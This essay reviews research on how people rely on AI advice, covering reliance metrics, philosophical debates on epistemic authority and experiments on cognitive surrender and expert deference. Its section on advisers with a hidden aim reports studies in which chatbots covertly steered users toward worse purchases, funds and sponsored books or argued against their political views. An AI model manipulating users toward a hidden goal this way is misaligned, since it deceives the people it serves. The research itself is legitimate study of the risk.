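Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad and the general tendency to accept advice. If H is the share of right advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice, then

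d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell good advice from bad, and someone who follows 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice. For the people who saw plain advice about hotel reviews, d′ comes to about 0.04. The average rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets give 0.43. In both, c is about 0.6, so people were reluctant to change their minds and not very good at choosing when to do so.

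A reliance score can improve when people accept more advice, even if they are no better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of advice that people handled correctly by 2 to 4 percentage points. People overrode wrong advice no more often than before, so the gain came from following more of the right advice.

Leaving out cases of agreement also hides how an AI can mislead people by confirming their wrong answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. Overall, the teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of their chances to adopt a correct one.

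The choice of test cases can reverse what counts as good behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues' program was 86% accurate, but they picked reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. If their errors were independent of the program's, the advice they saw was right in 45% of disagreements, so they would have done better to ignore it. Yet doing so would have scored 0% on relative AI reliance. On the same assumption, the program's advice at its normal accuracy would have been right in 83% of disagreements, and ignoring it would have been a serious mistake.

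### Estimates and written work

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

(final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first estimates that a repair will take 100 hours, sees a machine's estimate of 140 and settles on 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. An average can mislead, because a group in which half the people adopt the advice and half ignore it has the same average weight as a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice.

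The weight also does not show whether the person moved far enough. If neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight depends on the typical size of those errors. Suppose the person is typically off by 20 hours and the machine by 10. The best weight on the machine's estimate is then 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, and the combined estimate is typically off by about 9 hours. Because this is better than the machine alone, a person who adopted the machine's figure outright would be relying on it slightly too much.

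None of these measures suits an essay or a report, where a person may keep the structure of an AI's draft but rewrite every sentence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that studies of language models have mostly asked people for true-or-false judgements. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, instead had 47 people write about a short story and measured how closely their text resembled an AI's suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text more like it. Similarity shows influence, but it doesn't distinguish borrowing a good idea from borrowing a bad one.

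### Comparing people with an ideal user

If reliance counts as appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, people are judged on something they cannot know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with a machine do worse than the machine alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who look at the same experiments case by case often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

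Guo, Wu and colleagues compare people with an imaginary ideal user who sees the same case, the person's answer and the machine's answer, and knows how often each is right on similar cases. The ideal user can still be wrong, but makes the best choice possible with this information.

For example, suppose a user and a machine disagree 100 times, in two kinds of case that the user can tell apart. The machine has a 90% chance of being right in 60 of the cases and a 30% chance in the other 40. Always following the machine gives 54 + 12 = 66 right answers. The ideal user follows it only in the 60 and gets 54 + 28 = 82, so judging when to follow the machine can add at most 16 right answers.

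Now suppose a real person follows the machine 70 times, on 50 of the 60 favourable cases and 20 of the 40 unfavourable ones. This person can expect 66 right answers and gains nothing over always following. Someone who also followed it 70 times, but chose the best 70, would get 78. The framework then splits the 16 lost answers into two parts:

Reliance loss: (82 − 78) / 16 = 25%

Discrimination loss: (78 − 66) / 16 = 75%

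The person followed the machine somewhat too often, but most of the harm came from following it in the wrong cases. Warning the person to trust it less would address only the smaller part of the problem.

The same pattern appeared when Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, could not have revealed much about synergy because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user gained almost nothing from their answers.

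The method needs a known right answer and enough data to estimate who is right on each kind of case. When every case is different, a calculation based on past results can make the ideal user look better than any real user could be. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower figure by grouping similar cases. If participants had no chance to learn how accurate the machine was, part of the gap reflects what the experimenters told them.

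### When the machine is nearly always right

A score that counts only how often people follow wrong advice is misleading when the machine rarely errs. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 80%, with independent errors, so the machine is right in 96% of their disagreements. Over 10,000 cases, a person who always follows the machine makes 100 mistakes but gets the worst possible score, because they followed every piece of wrong advice. If they always kept their own answer instead, they would get a perfect score but make 2,000 mistakes.

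*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a better standard for someone checking a machine's output. The checker should change an answer only when the evidence for an error is stronger than

[P(answer right) / P(answer wrong)] × [cost of changing a right answer / cost of missing a wrong one]

The harm of each mistake here includes the benefit lost by not acting correctly. If one answer in 100 is wrong, and missing an error is as harmful as changing a right answer, the threshold is 99, so the checker needs to see something 99 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. If missing an error is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 2, and a moderate suspicion is enough. Over-reliance then means demanding too much evidence for the stakes before correcting the machine, so someone can accept every mistake in a particular batch without over-relying on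 it.

It is also hard to test how well people catch errors when errors are rare. A checker who faces two planted errors can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The paper suggests adding half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so a checker who caught both would score 2.5/3, or 83%. It also recommends combining results from several tests.

### Whether an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons

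Philosophers have debated the same choice, mostly with human experts in mind. An epistemic authority is someone better placed than oneself to find the truth about a subject. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the pre-emption thesis, which holds that the authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The thesis applies when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. The person still has their own reasons but doesn't use them to decide, just as a driver in a hurry doesn't weigh the hurry when deciding whether to stop at a red light.

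The main argument for pre-emption comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority and is about track records. In the example at the start of this section, a person who always follows the machine is right 85% of the time. If they overrule it in half of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, they are right only 77.5% of the time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green 75% of the time and, if their guesses are otherwise random, are right 62.5% of the time.

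Lackey (2018) replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that an expert's word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Zagzebski allows a patient to stop trusting a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but Lackey argues that the prescription looks absurd only because of other things the patient knows, so the patient is already weighing evidence. A person can also always follow an expert without setting their own reasons aside, since the expert's word may outweigh those reasons every time. And people would do better still by following the expert except when they know the expert is wrong.

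Lackey's last point is correct, but it depends on how well people recognise the exceptions. Suppose a person overrules the machine that is right 85% of the time only when they believe they have special knowledge. If that belief is justified, they are right 95% of the time, and if it is not, they are right 70% of the time. Overruling then improves accuracy only if the belief is justified in more than 60% of cases. Berger and colleagues' figures suggest that people find it hard to recognise the exceptions, since those who kept their own answer against the machine's were right only about 43% of the time. This favours something like Hexsel's limited version of pre-emption, in which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

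Lackey's side has a stronger case when the question calls for a numerical estimate. In the repair example, giving the machine's figure a weight of 0.8 produced a smaller error than adopting that figure alone, because the person's estimate still contained useful information. The track-record argument works for yes-or-no questions because they have no halfway answer. Agreement also poses a problem for pre-emption, as *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues. In the earlier example, a person and a machine who independently reach the same answer are right 93% of the time, but a person who sets their own reasons aside and keeps only the machine's verdict has grounds for only 85% confidence.

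### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, while others require only that it be reliably better placed to supply the truth. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in the basic sense. On this view, an AI system doesn't need an inner life to be an authority.

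Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could qualify as epistemic authorities but rejects pre-emption, the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasoning. A strong record may lead users to assume that a system's output already reflects whatever they know. Experts often reveal their limits by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but a system that returns only a verdict gives users little to question. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with such a verdict has no reasoning left to support the decision.

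Lange would have people defer by default to a system that has earned authority, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions applies, the user reaches the same answer as under pre-emption. The practical difference is that the user must keep thinking to notice when one does. This is hardest for the last condition, because users often cannot tell what a system took into account. Lange concedes that few current systems would meet the requirements for authority, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

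Lackey would judge experts partly as advisors, by how clearly they explain and how well they listen. This is risky when the advisor is a language model, because it can explain a wrong answer as clearly and patiently as a right one. Welzel and Vincent note that readers may take a consistent tone and a well-organised argument as signs of expertise. Until someone has checked a system's record on similar questions, fluent explanations are weak evidence that people should defer to it.

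### Moral questions

The 71% figure depends on someone having checked the machine's answers against the truth. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, observes that there is no uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right. A model's agreement with most people on moral questions is evidence only that it can predict majority opinion. Reliance scores have the same problem because they also depend on knowing the right answers. Experimenters can still measure influence, though, by randomly assigning which defensible option an AI favours and seeing whether people tend to choose it.

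Taking moral advice can still be reasonable. Lackey describes someone who knows they are bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If they weigh the colleague's opinion against their own impressions, the same weakness may distort their judgement. Paulina Sliwa argues that moral advice is useful partly because it stops people from reasoning their way to the answer that suits them. Zagzebski defends moral authority too, and trusts reflective people to recognise who is wise.

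These arguments hold only if there is some reason to think that the adviser has better moral judgement, such as a record of verdicts that the person later accepted on reflection. A machine could in principle acquire such a record, but people do not seem to demand one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI advice influenced moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent.

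Many practical questions combine facts with values. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that expert opinions often include values from outside the expert's field. Suppose an operation raises a patient's chance of survival from 70% to 80% but causes lasting pain. A doctor or a machine may know far more than the patient about the odds of survival, and the patient has good reason to defer on those. Whether the improvement is worth the pain depends on what the patient cares about, and medical accuracy gives neither adviser authority over that. A bare recommendation to operate hides this value judgement, so the patient should ask for the probabilities separately.

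### Whether the objections apply equally to human experts

Zagzebski argues that a self-governing person who wants the truth will sometimes conclude that someone else is more likely to find it, and that believing them is then an exercise of self-government. This answers the objection that deferring to a machine gives up autonomy, which would apply equally to deferring to a doctor or a lawyer. The objection is stronger when people cannot choose or leave the adviser. A patient can often find another doctor, but a clerk has to use whatever software the employer installs. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what people see without their noticing. Newspapers, employers and religious communities can do this too, so the difference is one of degree.

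Responsibility is a better reason to treat machines differently, because a human expert can answer for a mistake and a machine cannot. But human experts do not always meet this standard. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist has not seen the test results and is relying only on a brief word from a colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist could not answer the patient's questions and so, in Lackey's view, should not have stated it flatly. A doctor who passes on a machine's diagnosis without knowing the grounds is in a similar position, except that the oncologist can go back to the colleague, who is also accountable for the opinion. With a machine, the hospital has to decide in advance who will answer for errors. This objection concerns who should answer for a decision, and it does not show that believing the machine is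 irrational.

People can also lose an independent check when they defer to each other. A second radiologist who reads the first one's report before looking at the scan may repeat its mistakes. The danger is greater with machines because a thousand hospitals can use copies of one model that all fail on the same kind of scan, whereas doctors with different training are less likely to all make the same mistake.

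Deference also makes agreement between person and machine misleading. In the example at the start, when the two agreed independently, they were right 93% of the time. If the person simply adopts the machine's answer, the two always agree and are right 85% of the time. A manager who sees two matching answers may still assume 93%. When a machine asks for approval before acting, approval from someone who defers to it is misleading in the same way, because it adds no information about whether the machine is right.

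A person can avoid this by writing down their own answer before seeing the machine's, even if they then act on the machine's. This fits Lackey's view, on which the person's own reasons still count as evidence, better than strict pre-emption, on which those reasons have no further use. The decision is the same either way, but the recorded disagreement lets the organisation check later whether the machine deserved to be followed.

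## How far the public follows wrong advice

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's helps only if people are willing to form one or admit that they have none. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how well people without special training do this. In many of them, researchers planted the AI's mistakes because a good AI makes too few to measure how people respond to them.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

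Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model nearly always made up a wrong answer.

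In the first experiment, people asked the model questions live. In the later experiments, they saw wrong answers the model had given earlier, and in the last one these appeared whether or not anyone had asked. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
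|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| No payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Unrequested advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Unrequested advice, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

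In the third row, people without AI got 28% of the questions right, answered "I don't know" to 17% and got 55% wrong. People with AI got 89% wrong. Of those 34 extra wrong answers per hundred questions, 16 replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a right answer. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice people had asked for. This matters because search engines and office software now often show an AI's answer before the user has thought about the question.

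These results don't show how often AI is wrong, because the researchers chose the questions to make it fail. When they tried the same six questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, every model failed on the hardest question, but the models were often right on the others. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

Following the AI may have been sensible delegation for someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right, since they had some reason to expect the same here. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was so bad, but people should be judged on what they could have known at the time. It is harder to excuse them for giving up right answers. Some of those answers would presumably have been lucky guesses, but others must have been given up by people who remembered the film.

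### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a step to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

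Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

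People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users' confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and was not noticeably lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it did slightly better overall, since the average of 71.0 and 31.5 is 51.3. If people responded in the same way to a chatbot of any quality, access to one would improve their scores as long as it was right on more than 36% of these questions:

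(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answers unaided. Wrong advice lowered scores by 14.3 points across all questions, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the advice had no effect on the other questions, it lowered scores by about 27 points on those where people did consult the chatbot. In that case, people would have answered correctly without the chatbot on only about a third of the questions where they followed its wrong advice.

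Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, which is the main measure of surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. The experiments don't directly measure how much people think before adopting an answer, so a person who worked through the problem and fell for the tempting answer would also count as having surrendered.

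The high rates of following seem to contradict Berger and colleagues, who found that people with a wrong answer switched to the machine's right one only 34% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the studies counted different cases. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases in which the person had already given a different answer, whereas Shaw and Nave also counted cases in which the person would have agreed with the chatbot anyway. Whether people answer before seeing the advice probably matters too. Older research on advice usually asked people for their own estimate first, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in such studies typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser. In the newer experiments, people could read the AI's answer before they had one of their own to defend. No experiment described here compared the two orders directly, so this explanation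 is plausible but untested.

### Money, feedback and deadlines

Payment made people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues used a payment rule that made answering worthwhile only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. In the experiment that reminded people of the payment at every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

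Even when paid, participants with AI declined at most 8% of the questions. In the first paid experiment, the payment rule implies an average loss over six questions of about 8 cents for people without AI and about 38 cents for people with it. Payment made both groups slightly more willing to decline, by similar amounts, although the researchers had predicted a smaller effect among people with AI. The sums were tiny, so larger stakes might have more effect.

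In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight after each question whether they had got it right.

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92.2% instead of 87.6%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2, while their general tendency to accept advice changed little. This is more useful than becoming suspicious of all advice. Payment and feedback were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown.

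Even with payment and feedback, people scored almost 19 points lower with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than they did alone. They also had less to gain from help, because they did much better on the questions when they tried. With a chatbot that was right half the time, they averaged 63.3%, about the same as without it.

Researchers can easily give people feedback in an experiment because they know the right answers. Outside experiments, people may not learn that advice was wrong until months later, if they learn at all.

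Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each question. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). But people with the time limit who rejected a wrong answer were less able to find the right one. In the pooled results, they corrected a wrong chatbot 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit.

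A deadline also makes good advice more valuable. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% right when the chatbot's advice was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. So if a manager gives staff too little time to think, their results depend heavily on the quality of the machine.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the experiments described so far, the AI's mistakes benefited nobody. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues studied AI advisers designed to steer people towards a worse choice, and published the results in *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people each talked to one of three AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones,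 and people rated the options before and after the conversation.

The first adviser was neutral. The second had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same aim and also had a set of established psychological tactics.

The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly 5 to 8. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean 5 to 8 times as many people were misled. If 20% of people would have preferred the worse option anyway, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 5 gives 5 to 4, or 56% of people. The measured shifts were as large as 38 percentage points for the purchases and 20 for the personal problems.

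The tactics did not reliably make the manipulation more effective. The preprint *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025) concludes that manipulation could spread without much expertise, since a simple instruction to pursue the hidden aim was enough.

Most people still called the two misaligned advisers helpful. For purchases, 86.8% and 78.9% did so, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For personal problems, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. People were therefore at most about 1.2 times as likely to call the neutral adviser helpful as a misaligned one, so a "helpful" rating is very weak evidence of honesty. A company that judges its AI adviser by customer satisfaction could easily miss this kind of problem. Some participants did mention possible ulterior motives without being asked.

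The choices in this experiment were imaginary. The advisers also had each participant's personality profile and at least ten turns of conversation, which is more than many real advisers would get. Two other experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on those advantages. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a test in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every outcome. The share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

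In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people use either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book that they would actually receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people picked those books. Because they were chosen at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest, so the experiment measured how much the chatbots influenced people's choices but not whether that influence harmed them.

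### Disliking AI and following it anyway

Two well-known findings about attitudes to algorithms date from before chatbots were common. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person.

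The two findings are compatible, because aversion in the 2015 experiments arose after people saw the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2019 experiments generally had not seen it fail. In most of the 2026 experiments, people did not find out that the AI was wrong, so they had little reason to become averse to it. Feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment did expose the AI's errors, but people followed more of its right answers, which plain aversion would have led them to reject as well.

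What people say about AI advice can also differ from what they do with it. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined getting advice about the stock market and were generally less willing to follow it if AI had played a part. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money at stake, and found that they responded more favorably to the AI advice.

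Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, looked for the same gap within individuals. In two early experiments (Musso and Kappes, 2023), 138 and then 578 people said whether they preferred advice from an AI or a person. They then played an investment game for real money, with advice from one or the other in each of 32 or 26 rounds. The researchers measured how much they took the advice into account.

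In 2026 the group found that disliking AI did not reduce its influence. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс, in *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), reports that people's sense that the advice was useful outweighed their dislike of its source. It is reasonable to take good advice from an adviser one dislikes, so this is not over-reliance in itself. But it means an organisation can't count on its staff's scepticism about AI to protect it from the AI's mistakes.

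People may rate an adviser highly without being swayed by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. People rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots also shared more facts and gave their opinions more often. Yet donations were much the same in all three groups. One possible reason is that a donation depends largely on what a person cares about, rather than on facts the AI could supply. Another is that some conversations raised donations while others lowered them, which would leave the average unchanged.

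### Opinions that nobody asked the AI about

The best evidence against large effects is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The experiment tests the effect of an AI system's lean, meaning the option it favours when more than one is defensible.

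Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of one question (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income covertly. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. If the covert arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So low exposure explains only part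 of the gap between the covert and open effects. The chatbot's instructions also limited it to a passing mention, at most once in a relevant conversation.

In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which quietly took a favourable view of it with some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments in the later test, and a shift of 0.101 remained after three weeks. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but a slanted chatbot seems to have much more influence when people are discussing the subject with it.

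This helps reconcile the field experiment with the others. In Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, nobody had asked for the advice, but it answered the question people were facing. The same is true of a *Science Advances* study described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues as they wrote. Asking for advice therefore seems to matter less than having a question to settle, though no single experiment has compared the two conditions. The field experiment's result is reassuring about political opinions in general use, but less so about a loan officer or shopper who consults the AI to settle the same matter it is slanted on.

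### Why people follow

Two findings support the explanation that people take the AI's answer to save effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, wrong answers had less effect on people who enjoy demanding thought and on those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, though this is only a correlation. Paying people made them ask for less advice and follow less of it, so at least some of them were already able to do better.

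Saving effort cannot explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because that response takes the least effort. Writing "blue" because a chatbot did is no easier than leaving the box empty.

A better explanation is that people seem to treat the AI's answer as their own knowledge, and so feel sure enough to respond. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, access to AI raised confidence by 46 points while accuracy fell by 18. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Earlier research found that searching the web also led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The rise in confidence is well supported, but it is less clear that it causes people to follow the AI. They might decide to use the answer for some other reason and feel confident afterwards.

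Trust probably contributes as well. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected the trust ratings.

Both research teams suggest that a smooth, confident answer weakens the doubt that would normally make a person stop and think. This fits the results, but it is still a conjecture because neither team varied the wording. A direct test would give some people a wrong answer in polished sentences and others the same answer as a single word or in clumsy prose. If both groups followed it equally often, fluency would not be the cause.

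Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that having an answer to hand may make it feel easier to commit to one. A person may feel less responsible for a mistake that came from a machine. People may also assume that researchers would not build a tool into a survey unless it worked. None of the experiments separates these explanations.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people defer mainly to save effort, paying them or holding them accountable should help, and both have shown some effect. If they mistake the AI's knowledge for their own, they need a way to find out what they know without it. Greater skill might help in either case, since an expert can check an answer with less effort and has more knowledge to check it against.

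## Whether professional skill protects against deference

Expertise should help people find mistakes in a machine's diagnosis or calculation. But many professional decisions have no single right answer. Two competent statisticians can analyse the same data in different, equally defensible ways and reach opposite conclusions. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make these choices themselves.

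### An agent whose opinions came from a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. To be worth keeping, the service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%.

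The work involved four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
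| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences takes the change over time at farms that used the service and subtracts the change at farms that did not. The alternative compares the output of the two groups after adjusting for other differences between them. Such choices can change the answer. For example, advice to use more fertiliser might raise yield per hectare but lower yield per dollar spent.

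Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing") that a coin flip determined which side the agent favored for each decision by each participant, and that participants did not know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

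The coin flip makes it possible to measure influence when no option is correct. Suppose 90% of analysts would measure yield per hectare if left alone. They would agree 90% of the time with an agent that happened to favour the same measure, which would look like deference even if they ignored the agent completely. With a coin flip, half of them get an agent that favours the other measure, and analysts who ignore that agent agree with it only 10% of the time. Average agreement is then

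0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

and it stays at 50% whatever the analysts' own preferences are. Apart from chance, anything above 50% is the agent's doing.

Participants' choices matched the agent's lean, which was set by a coin flip, on 86% of the analytical decisions. On average, they chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other one, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent proposed, its lean determined about 72% of these decisions. On the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice either way, and the lean matched that choice half the time by chance.

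In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant took one, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. When the agent argued against a side that a participant had already taken, the participant switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or substantial. Each person made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions, so there was much less data.

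But the agent could influence the recommendation without arguing for it. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four earlier leans alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. Presumably the choice of measure and method pushed the estimated benefit above or below the board's threshold, which led to the recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The agent's lean also came with a 23-point rise in how often people recommended a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but this could be chance (p = 0.110).

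### Persuasion or going along

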